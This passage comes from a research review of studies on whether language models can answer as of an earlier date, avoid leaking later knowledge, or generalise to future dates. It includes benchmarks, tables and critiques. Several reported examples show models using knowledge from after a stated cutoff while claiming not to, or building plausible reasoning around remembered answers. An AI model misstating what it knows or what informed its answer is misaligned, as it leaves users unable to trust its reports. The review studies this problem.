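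The first two figures are less impressive than they look, because a model could succeed half the time by chance. This is true of a model that changed its yes-or-no answers at random, and also of one whose definitions varied at random, since any rise in s counts as a success, however small.

Some answers that the third dataset counts as correct are also doubtful. One question asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, for a model whose memory ends in 2009. The dataset's answer is Morocco, which was due to host before it withdrew and Equatorial Guinea replaced it. But African football's governing body only chose Morocco in 2011. Another question asks for a prediction, made in 2021, of Nvidia's share price in 2023, and the dataset's answer is "gradual growth". Historical records are much better evidence of what people knew at a given date than of what they would have predicted.

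Some failures may occur simply because the model ignores the date. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly named Nawaz Sharif, but wrongly gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. When they removed the year from a larger set of questions, six models still correctly answered between 51% and 60% of the questions they had previously got right. A model that answers 2021 to the Tokyo question may therefore be ignoring the date, rather than failing to suppress later knowledge.

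### Making the model restate the date

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried two additions to the same prompt. Self-Recall is an instruction to write one sentence stating the model's cutoff before answering. Question-Recall is an instruction to write one sentence of relevant facts with their years.

The table gives success rates on the dataset of causally related events, where an answer counts as a success only if it matches the dataset's answer for the earlier date.

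| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction alone | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With Self-Recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With Question-Recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step halved its success rate. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to retrieve facts about the subject from after the cutoff date. In one example, a model answering as if its knowledge ended in 2004 was asked when YouTube's Partner Program launched. When it reasoned step by step, it recalled that YouTube began in 2005 and answered 2007. When it first wrote that its knowledge ended in 2004, it chose "Never launched".

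These success rates are much higher than those in the earlier study. With the same instruction, and counting any change of answer as a success, GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of questions, compared with 14.4% in the earlier study. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the increase. But to explain all of it, this filter would have to remove about three quarters of the dataset, even if it kept every question on which GPT-4o had succeeded before. Other differences, such as the version of GPT-4o, probably matter too. The 19.2% therefore applies to one set of models and one setup, and other setups can give quite different figures.

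They also built a benchmark of 900 wars, battles and other events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. Each question is whether an event has ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before it. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "No" 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with both recall sentences. However, "No" was the right answer at every cutoff they tested, so a prompt that makes a model answer "No" more often would raise the score even if the year had no effect on its answers. Adding cutoffs a few years after each event, where the right answer is "Yes", would show whether this happened.

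A model can answer correctly for an earlier date while still using later information. One model, prompted to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2020, was asked whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador. It described the parliamentary vote of June 2021 in its step-by-step reasoning, then wrote that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "No". Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts cannot guarantee true forgetting.

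### Later facts in text about the past

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes longer answers as well as single facts. The benchmark measures temporal leakage, the use of information from after the date in the prompt, in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

One task gives the model a cutoff date and asks for the exact date of an unexpected event that happened after it. The researchers first checked that the model could recall the event's date without a cutoff, because a model that doesn't know the date can't leak it. The table shows how often each model gave the true date despite being told not to use information from after the cutoff.

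| Model | Cutoff 1 week before event | 1 month before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

The models leaked more when the event was closer to the cutoff. But the questions reveal that the event happened. One question, for example, is when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground off Italy, causing 32 deaths. Someone asked this a week before the accident would be baffled. The task therefore measures whether a model declines to answer, which it can do without representing the world as it was at the earlier date.

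Open-ended tasks are closer to future-conditioning. In one, the prompt gives a date such as 1 July 2016 and asks for notable computer science papers published that year. GPT-4o's list on object detection included YOLO9000, which appeared on 25 December 2016. When the prompt included an instruction to use no later information, 77% to 86% of lists contained at least one paper from after the date. On average, about 34% of the papers in a list postdated it. Liu and colleagues give 50% as the natural baseline, so the date had a modest effect.

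Another task asks for five facts about a topic, such as Facebook. The share of answers containing later facts was 12.5% with the simplest prompt and 10.2% with an explicit cutoff for GPT-4o, 19.8% and 20.8% for Claude, and 13.8% and 14.0% for Gemini. The simplest prompt contains no date according to the paper's appendix, but the version in the paper's overview does. If the appendix is right, telling the models to use only information from before a certain year hardly changed how often they included later facts.

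Low leakage can also be hard to interpret. In the fourth task, GPT-4o predicted the share prices of large technology companies a year ahead. The proportion of its predictions within 3% of the true price fell from 86.6% to 7.2% when it was explicitly told to ignore later information. But the average difference between its predictions and human analysts' predictions rose from about $72 to $491. The benchmark uses this difference to measure quality, so GPT-4o seems to have become much worse at the task.

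Stock splits are another possible explanation. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares 20-for-1 in mid-2022, after most of the dates in the prompts but before all the dates to predict. Amazon shares cost about $3,400 in September 2021, so a sensible forecaster at that time would have given a figure in the thousands. If the analysts' figures are adjusted for the splits, as archived figures usually are, a model that successfully answered from the earlier date would appear to have made an enormous error. Comparing the errors company by company would test this.

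Asking a model to check its own answer helped in some tasks. But when GPT-4o reviewed its lists of papers, it reported no leakage in 161 of 294 trials, although about 80% of the lists contained some. In another case, the model was asked to describe Facebook as of the end of 2011 and mentioned that the company went public in May 2012. On review, it correctly flagged this as later than the cutoff, but replaced it with another detail from 2012, that the offering raised $16 billion.

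*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes such failures to models' inability to judge when a piece of their knowledge became available. Its method uses a separate process to check each claim and regenerate the answer if necessary. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains models to keep to the stated date, which reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% in its tests. Models trained only on text up to a given year, as in *DatedGPT* (2026), have no later knowledge to suppress.

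### Simulated against true ignorance

A model may use later knowledge without mentioning it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tests for this by measuring forecast accuracy. The study gave nine models yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The paper defines older questions as those that resolved before every model's cutoff, and newer questions as those that resolved after every model's cutoff. (It gives the total number of questions as both 470 and 477. Its list of models gives at most 201 older and 276 newer questions per model, which adds up to 477.)

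The prompt told every model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. This puts the model in simulated ignorance on the older questions, while on the newer ones it is truly ignorant. The measure is the difference between the two Brier scores:

gap = average score on newer questions − average score on older questions

If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the gap would be about zero. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. Weighting the paper's figures by the number of models gives an average remaining gap of about 0.07.

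The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving gaps of 0.010 and 0.111. The paper suggests that models memorise elections more deeply because people write so much about them. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much coverage each event received.

A small gap also doesn't prove ignorance. Suppose a model remembers that an event happened and would normally give it a 95% probability, which earns a Brier score of 0.0025. If the instruction makes it answer 50% instead, it scores 0.25, the same as a forecaster with no information. On questions like this, the model could close the gap entirely by hedging, without forgetting anything. The 52% shows that the instruction failed, but the other 48% may reflect hedging rather than knowledge the model stopped using.

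The gaps remained when the models reasoned before answering, even though their written reasoning rarely referred explicitly to anything after the cutoff. An automated audit found no such reference in more than 98% of the texts, and human reviewers agreed with the audit on 94% of a sample of 36.

An example in *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) shows how hard such leakage is to spot. The prompt told the Kimi K2 model not to use knowledge from after May 2002, gave it a few economic figures from 2005, and asked for the US central bank's interest rate in May 2006. The model reasoned from the 1990s that the bank raises rates by a quarter of a point at a time, so eight meetings in a year would take the rate from 3% to 5%, which was the actual rate. This could be sound reasoning, or the model could have remembered the number and fitted an argument to it, and the text would look the same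 either way.

### Harder questions or leaked answers

The newer questions may be harder, an objection that also applies to tests of recall. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* checks this against human forecasters, using their predictions from the first two weeks of each question. They scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but that seems to be the gap without the cutoff instruction. The gap with the instruction, about 0.07, is the fairer comparison and is still about six times the human one.

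Comparing two models on the same questions is a better reply to the objection. GPT-5.1 has a cutoff of September 2024, so it could not have seen the outcomes of questions that resolved from October to December 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a later cutoff and could have seen them. If these questions were simply hard, both models should have done badly.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Brier score, late-2024 questions | Brier score, questions after both cutoffs |
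|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2024 or January 2025 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek did clearly better on the late-2024 questions but slightly worse on questions that neither model could have seen, so its late-2024 lead probably doesn't come just from better forecasting.

The comparison can't show whether DeepSeek recalled the outcomes or only the background. A model trained on news from November 2024 can forecast December better, even if its training text didn't include the result. The paper argues that it controlled for this because both models had the same time between question and outcome, but DeepSeek's training text still ran three or four months later. This hardly matters for the paper's main claim, since the instruction also forbade using the background.

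The paper gives two cutoffs for DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2024 in its list of models and January 2025 in this comparison. If the earlier one is right, the training data may lack the outcomes of some December questions. That would make DeepSeek's score worse and the leakage look smaller than it was, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine the result. A bigger weakness is that the comparison involves only one pair of models and has no margin of error.

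The two sets of questions are also less cleanly separated than the definitions suggest. The paper uses a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon as an example of true ignorance for a Gemini Pro model. The ceasefire began in November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff that the paper lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model gave the ceasefire a probability of only 45%, and its reasoning cited a report from 25 November 2024, although the prompt had told it to ignore everything after 2022. If the newer set contains other questions like this, some models may have had an advantage there too, and the measured gaps would be too small.

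### Why reasoning models do better on one test and worse on another

Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, did far better on causally related events. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on about 71% of these questions and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that reasoning models did worse than other models. The average gap between simulated and true ignorance was 0.086 for its three reasoning models, which include DeepSeek-R1, and 0.064 for the other six.

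The two studies measure different things. To answer the Tokyo question correctly, a model has to choose 2020 instead of 2021. It can do this by remembering the pandemic and noticing that nobody in 2018 knew about it. Later knowledge may even help, because the model then knows which answer to avoid. The test measures how well the model portrays someone in 2018, and reasoning should help with that.

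On a forecasting question, the model has no such alternative answer to work out. It has to give a probability, and anything it remembers about the outcome can move that probability closer to the correct answer. A reasoning model could therefore write convincingly as an earlier forecaster while still giving a more accurate probability because of what it remembers.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* concludes that reasoning models are worse at suppressing knowledge, and suggests that training has taught them to build acceptable arguments for answers they already have. The gaps are weak evidence for this, because a model that remembers more starts with a larger gap. In an invented example, the instruction reduces one model's gap from 0.172 to 0.086 and another's from 0.080 to 0.064. The first model still has the larger gap, but it closed half of it, while the second closed only a fifth. To compare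 how well models suppress knowledge, researchers need the share of the original gap that each group closed.

The results for step-by-step prompts only partly fit this account. Such a prompt halved GPT-4o's success in the experiment by Asai and colleagues but hardly affected GPT-OSS-120B, which is already a reasoning model and did best with the plain instruction. Training a model to reason and asking an ordinary model to reason seem to have different effects here. The best way to settle this would be to give the same models both kinds of question and score the answers and the probabilities.

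### From the past to the future

To answer as if it were 2018, a model has to ignore what it knows about later events, such as the pandemic. If the prompt says it is 2035, the model has no record of the intervening years and must infer what happened or take it from the prompt. How well a model suppresses later knowledge therefore doesn't show how well it would extrapolate.

Eliseev and Seleznev compare a model's forecasts under two prompts that give the same economic figures and knowledge cutoff but different dates for "today". One is a real date, such as May 2005, and the other is far beyond the model's release. They argue that a model using only the figures and its knowledge from before the cutoff should produce the same distribution of forecasts for both dates. Every model they tested failed this test.

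Leakage is one explanation, since the model may remember what happened after 2005. But irrelevant dates can also change a model's answers, so the test needs several fake dates to measure that noise. A careful forecaster might also reasonably be less sure how a central bank behaves decades after the forecaster's information ends.

Their second test moves the knowledge cutoff up to the real date, and they describe a bias that could appear there even with no leakage. For 2005, the model's training data includes policy debates, speeches and much else that the prompt leaves out, but for a date beyond that data, the model has only the few numbers in the prompt. Accuracy on past dates may therefore overstate how well the same model would do on future ones, even if it follows every instruction about what to ignore.

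Text in a prompt can lead a model to ignore the date in a question. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models about past facts, such as who was US president in July 2007, and added a true paragraph about a later period, such as the 2024 election. Scores for five models fell by an average of 47.66%, compared with 18.17% when the question was about the present and the paragraph was out of date. Qwen2.5-72B gave the answer from the later paragraph 64.2% of the time, even though the question named the earlier date. For future-conditioning, this suggests that a few paragraphs of news from 2035 may change a model's output more than the date alone.

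A model given only a future date may just repeat what is true now. Zhu and colleagues also asked who would hold various positions in 2050, and counted "Unknown" as the right answer. Llama 3 8B answered "Unknown" to only 2% of these questions, compared with 62% of questions about dates before the position or organisation existed. GPT-4o gave that answer almost every time in both cases. Eleven of the 15 models did better on the impossible past dates than on 2050.

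Working out the consequences of a changed premise is the ability most likely to matter for both past and future dates. The Tokyo question tests whether a model that sets aside the pandemic also changes the date of the Games. A similar test for the future could give a model a page dated 2035 that mentions a pandemic in 2032, then ask about something the page leaves out, such as how many spectators attended the 2032 Olympics. No single answer would be right, but a model that described full stadiums without comment would have accepted the premise and missed its consequences.

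## Models trained on dated text

Most language models learn from documents in no particular order and without reliable dates. Hubinger and colleagues thought it quite likely that developers could train a model to generalise to the future, even if models don't by default, and they made two proposals.

One approach is to train on text in the order people wrote it, so that at every point the model has trained only on earlier text and has to predict what comes later. A request about next month would then resemble its training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the data moves forward day by day, every example covers a tiny step, and if it moves in jumps of years, there are very few examples. Another problem, which they don't mention, is that ordinary training adjusts the parameters after each batch to make that batch more probable. This teaches the model the news of March, but it doesn't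 reward the February parameters for having predicted that news. A model could therefore train on decades of text in order without learning to forecast.

The other proposal is to mark every document with its true date and web address. A user could then set the date to 2050 and the address to a trusted site. Hubinger and colleagues want developers to keep false labels out of the training data, because a model trained on them could treat a future date as another error. Accurate labels should make the model less likely to treat the document as mislabelled or fictional. But even with accurate labels, the training loss wouldn't constrain the model's predictions for text dated 2050.

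Researchers have tested parts of both proposals, mostly on small models. A model may stay within its period, become less certain about later years, or predict later facts correctly, and these are separate results. For example, a model could write flawless 1913 prose and give suitably vague answers about 1920 without predicting anything that happened that year.

### Training in time order

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, tested something close to the first proposal in a side experiment. They sorted two datasets by month and trained a small version of T5, a Google model that learns to fill gaps in text, on each dataset one month at a time, in order. The model classified political affiliation best for each year just after training on that year's last month, then gradually got worse at it, but its predictions of news text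 kept improving for every year. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the same months in random order, so it doesn't show whether training in chronological order made T5 any better at predicting the next month.

*Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024) makes prediction of the next year the explicit goal. Its models assign a probability to each word of a document from year i, given the earlier words and all the documents from previous years:

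p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

Here D₁ is the collection of documents from the first year, and so on. Because the earlier years are an input, training does reward the model for predicting the next one. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* reports that such models predicted later text better than models without this history. The test documents were abstracts, and a model could do well on those just by extending the trend of a topic that has become more common each year. This extrapolation is modest, but it is closer to real foresight than most of the results below.

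### A year in front of every sentence

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of date labels in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They took a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018, hid a name or date in each sentence and trained T5 to restore it. They trained one model with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each sentence, and a control model on the same sentences without the prefix. They also trained nine separate models, one for each year, and used the 2018 model for anything later.

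The models were tested on held-out news and on unfinished statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", where the right answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the right one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Facts, 2010–18 | Facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
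| No date | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year prefix | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix helped the model answer for the right year. For 2014, it correctly placed the quarterback Peyton Manning at the Denver Broncos, while the control model named his former team. The prefix also improved scores for 2019 and 2020, because the model was better at carrying unchanged facts forward. Dhingra and colleagues report that no model predicted the facts that changed after 2018.

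One of the paper's examples looks like an exception but is more likely the result of leakage than foresight. For 2019, the model with the prefix correctly named the Brexit Party as Nigel Farage's party, which he joined only early that year. T5's original training data came from web text collected in April 2019, after he had joined.

Perplexity on the news rose from 11.3 for the training years to 13.6 for 2019–20 with the prefix, and from 11.7 to 14.4 without it. The lower perplexity with the prefix doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything specific to 2019 from the label "2019". Researchers could test this by also running the 2019 articles with the label "2018". If perplexity is no higher with that label, the model has only learned to associate large numbers with recent news.

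The results on confidence are more encouraging. Dhingra and colleagues took statements that a model had completed correctly for 2018 and moved the year forward to 2029. The model's confidence in the 2018 answer fell, and with the prefix it fell faster for answers that had changed between 2010 and 2020. This is sensible, since a footballer who has changed clubs before may well do so again.

They also wrote 86 questions about future locations and measured the entropy of the answers, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more cities or countries. Entropy was higher for things that move often, such as the NBA All-Star Game, than for things that never move, such as Seattle's Space Needle. But after 2022, the model with the prefix became less certain even about things that never move. Part of its uncertainty may therefore come from the unfamiliar year rather than from anything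 it learned about how long facts last.

### Sources, date classifiers and experts

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested source labels by putting web addresses in front of training documents and dropping them at the end of training. This made training up to 33% faster, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could improve the model's output. A label can therefore affect what a model writes, as the second proposal requires.

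*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars to compare training with and without labels, and found that labels can make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is reading from a short extract. By analogy, a model that always sees a date label during training might become worse at dating unlabelled text.

Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, trained one model both to restore missing words and to classify documents by publication date. They used Bayesian methods to separate real changes in language from anachronism. Such a classifier can only assign dates it learned in training, so it is better suited to studying the past than to conditioning on a future date such as 2050.

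*TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate model, called an expert, on text from each period. For a question about 2015, the program switches off all the experts trained on later text. This improved accuracy on time-sensitive questions by about 3% over models of similar size. The program would use all the experts for a question about either 2040 or 2050, because none was trained on later text.

### Adding and subtracting years

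Nylund and colleagues' main experiments treat a year as a change to a model's parameters. They fine-tune T5 on text from one year, then subtract the original parameters θ from the new ones:

τ₂₀₁₅ = θ₂₀₁₅ − θ

Adding a year's time vector, τ, to the original parameters gives the model for that year. Vectors for nearby years were more similar, and the more two vectors differed, the worse one year's model did on the other year's text. For news text and the smallest T5, the correlation between similarity and the loss in performance was −0.87.

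Mixing the vectors for two years, for example half of 2015 and half of 2020, gives a model for a year between them. This worked well for classifying political affiliation. On the years in between, the 2015 and 2020 models had average F1 scores of 0.689 and 0.697 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the equal mix scored 0.777, and models trained on the right year scored 0.834. The mix made up more than half of the difference without any training on those years. The benefit was much smaller for predicting news text.

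Extrapolation would mean continuing the line past 2020, by adding more than 100% of the later vector and subtracting some of the earlier one. Nylund and colleagues kept their mixes between 0 and 100%. When their abstract mentions better performance on future periods, it refers to something else:

τₖ ≈ α₁τⱼ + α₂τₖᴸᴹ − α₃τⱼᴸᴹ

In this formula, j is a year with labelled examples of the task, k is a later year without them, and the vectors marked LM come from training on ordinary text. The method needs text from year k, so it can't produce a model for a year that hasn't happened. It could be useful to a company whose text is more recent than its labels.

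Even the reported gains may be too high, because Nylund and colleagues tried 324 combinations of the three weights for each target year and reported the best one. Rescaling the old vector also helped on many tasks, although it adds no information about the later year. Within the training years, too, averaging all the yearly vectors gave a worse perplexity on news text (34.7) than training one model on all the years (29.2).

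### Tuning a model to a chosen year

Fine-tuning can also change which year a model's answers reflect. *Set the Clock* trained Llama 2 on 5,000 questions whose answers change over time, using the answers for a single year without naming it. The tuned model then answered different questions that also gave no date.

Tuning the largest version to 2022 raised its F1 score on that year's answers from 17.2 to 27.9. A prompt with the phrase "as of year 2022" and five examples did almost as well, at 27.4. Tuning to 2010 multiplied the score for that year by up to 2.8.

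The tuning seems to select among answers the model already had. When the researchers scored each answer against the best-fitting correct answer from any year, tuning the model to 2022 hardly changed the score (55.9 before and 55.4 after). They also chose training questions that the model could already answer in some of its attempts.

Tuning a model to a particular year probably won't work for years after its training cutoff, because the model has no answers from those years to select. Llama 2's cutoff was September 2022, and tuning it to 2023 worked less well than tuning it to 2010, 2015 or 2019.

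### Writing in the style of another period

Whole passages are a harder test than short answers. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and training only on period text. They had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and used a separate model to estimate a date for each continuation. They compared the distribution of these dates with that for genuine text using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

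GPT-4o was told the year of publication and given examples of period prose. The divergence was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20, and the estimated dates peaked in the twenty-first century. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages reduced the divergence to 0.002. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, had a divergence of 0.006.

Human readers were harder to fool. The researchers chose topics that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which writers at the time often blamed on a fungus. Experts had to pick the genuine passage from a set that included three generated ones, and did so 56% of the time. They chose the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

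Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that avoiding anachronism may require training on period text from the start. However, GPT-1914 was not part of the human test, and its writing was less coherent than GPT-4o's. The main argument for training this way is that a model can't repeat modern ideas that weren't in its training text.

Prompted models have since improved a great deal. *Chronologic* (2026) compares them with Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931.

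| Model | Date fidelity | Error in years | Authenticity, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, post-trained | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 84.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |

Kimi K3 now matches the requested date more closely than Talkie does, though people still find Talkie's text somewhat more authentic. Underwood and colleagues' prompting result therefore applies to GPT-4o, not to current models in general. But Kimi K3 can imitate writing from 1913 because its training data contains a lot of it, and that data contains no writing from 2050.

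### Models that have never read later text

Researchers can use models trained only on text up to some year to study future-conditioning with known outcomes. For a model whose training text ends in 1930, the year 1950 is in the future, but researchers can check what happened. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues built an early series of such models, designed to contain no facts or changes in language from after their cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists English series with cutoffs from 1913 to 2024.

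These models mostly stay in their period. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913. They then measured how much 2,344 historical events surprised it and several similar models. Surprise is the negative log probability of the event's description and year, converted to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes:

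BPB = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 · number of bytes)

It began to rise around each model's cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on text about both periods, it stayed roughly flat.

The models still learned about some events after their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues' model could describe the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to later volumes of serial publications, which passed the date filter because libraries catalogue them under the year the series began. Talkie could correctly say who was US president in 1936. Such cases are rare, though. When Luo and colleagues asked for the year of an event and some information about it, the post-trained Talkie answered correctly for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and almost none after it.

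This test counts any correct answer about a later event as leakage, even if the model predicted the event. It can therefore show that a model's knowledge is limited to its period, but it can't measure how well the model predicts later events.

Surprise is also a poor measure of uncertainty, because it is high both when a model spreads its probability thinly over many outcomes and when it puts most of it on the wrong one. The score also includes the year itself, and a number such as 1964 is rare in text from before 1913, so it can raise the score whatever the event. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that surprise rose most for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. The levelling off could mean only that by 1960 the world already differed so much from the training text that later events could hardly be more surprising.

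A model may also invent an answer when asked about something later than its training data, as the 2024 version of *DatedGPT* did when asked about Claude Code, a product released in 2025. The series has twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained on web pages collected up to that year. A page can't be newer than its collection date but may be decades older, so collection dates are not the true dates that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

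The best evidence of successful prediction comes from finance. DatedGPT used each model to rate the following year's company news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price, then compared the ratings with the next day's returns. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating went with a return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure was 0.330 for the 2024 model, which had data from the whole period, so about 86% of the effect remained without later knowledge.

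This is real prediction, but of a narrow kind, because the headline supplies the news and the model only has to recognise whether it is good or bad for the company one day later. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes results from such models as a conservative lower bound on forecasting accuracy. A larger model with the same cutoff might do better.

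The evidence on longer-range predictions is mostly anecdotal and less impressive. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. That description is close to the world of 1930, although many people in 1930 would have predicted no better.

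Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and declines over time, and Luo and colleagues suggest similar work. A useful experiment would be to train a model on correctly dated documents up to 1930, then give it real newspaper text from 1935, 1940 and 1950 under several date labels. If the model extrapolates, it should assign each text the highest probability under its own year. If it assigns every text an equally high probability under "1930", the future labels have not improved its predictions. The researchers would first have to remove from the training data any 1940s newspapers that the library had filed under 1890, and they would also have to balance later words such as "television" across the texts.

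## Text written as if from the future

The simplest way to test how a model treats documents dated after its training cutoff is to show it one and ask whether the document is genuine.

### Judging newspaper excerpts

Hubinger and colleagues informally tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, by giving it newspaper excerpts under various dates and asking whether each excerpt was authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing in the text pointed to a particular year.

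The model text-davinci-002 could call an article inauthentic when it was dated 2050 and authentic when it was dated 2100, so it was not simply rejecting every date later than its training data. It also missed obvious clues, accepting odd-numbered years for an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections, though the US holds no midterms in those years, and a July date for an article about snow in New York. The model therefore seems to have reasoned little about what could have happened when, and some of the changes in its answers may just be noise that any change of date can produce.

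The rejections are also hard to interpret. The paper appeared in January 2023, when any newspaper article dated 2050 had to be fake, so a sensible person would have given the same answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that the year a model states can differ from the year its verb tenses imply. Similarly, a model could call an article fake but continue it as if it were real.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude only weakly that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction, and they do not report how many excerpts or trials they used. They also withdrew a related example. When they gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. They first added a future date to get a more serious attempt, but later replaced that example with one that attributes the document to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation.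 With that attribution, the model claims to present a full solution. Each published sample was a first attempt, so this is an early observation about old models rather than a measurement.

Fact-checking benchmarks are close to a larger version of the newspaper test, because models judge claims from before and after their cutoffs. The results conflict. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.1% on claims from before 2024 and 48.7% on the most recent ones. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o was more accurate on claims from after its cutoff (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%), as was GPT-3.5 (79.8% and 66.1%).

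A habit of calling unfamiliar claims false could produce both results. A model that always answers "false" scores 80% if 80% of the claims are false, but 50% if half of them are. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* suggests other reasons for the increase, such as human feedback that developers collected after the cutoff, and recent claims about older events. Reporting error rates separately for true claims, as HALLMARK does for genuine citations, would help decide between these explanations.

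### Stories that look back on 2022

Asking a model to write a future-dated document is a more direct test. Pham and Cunningham did this in the spring of 2023 for *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (2024), using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021 according to OpenAI. They asked about events of 2022 with two kinds of prompt. A direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked which was most likely to win. A "future narrative" prompt listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the presenter announce the winner.

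Two research assistants, using separate accounts, each ran every prompt 50 times per model, for a total of 100 trials per prompt per model. The table gives the share of trials that named the actual winner. Random guessing would score 20% for the acting awards, which had five nominees each, and 10% for Best Picture.

| Award (winner) | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
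|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | at most 32% | at most 31% | 13% | 42% |
| Picture (*CODA*) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

They also asked about monthly inflation and unemployment in the United States. Neither model gave figures in response to the direct prompts. In one story prompt, an unnamed economist recites the figures to undergraduates. In another, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, recites the figures for September 2021 to August 2022 in a speech set in October 2022.

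GPT-4 predicted unemployment well when Powell was the speaker. Its answers were close together, their median fell over the year, and their range contained the true rate every month. But unemployment had already been falling through 2021, so continuing that trend would also have predicted it well.

Inflation was harder to predict. With the economist as the speaker, the range of GPT-4's answers included the actual rate in only four months. With Powell as the speaker, the actual rate was an outlier among the answers in eight months, although the range always included the figure from a University of Michigan survey of inflation expectations. Pham and Cunningham count this as a partial success, which seems generous. They asked GPT-4 for actual inflation, which peaked at about 9% in June 2022, while the survey figure stayed near 5% all year. For October 2021, the middle 90% of GPT-4's answers ran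 from 2.5% to 6.25%, a range wide enough to include 5% easily.

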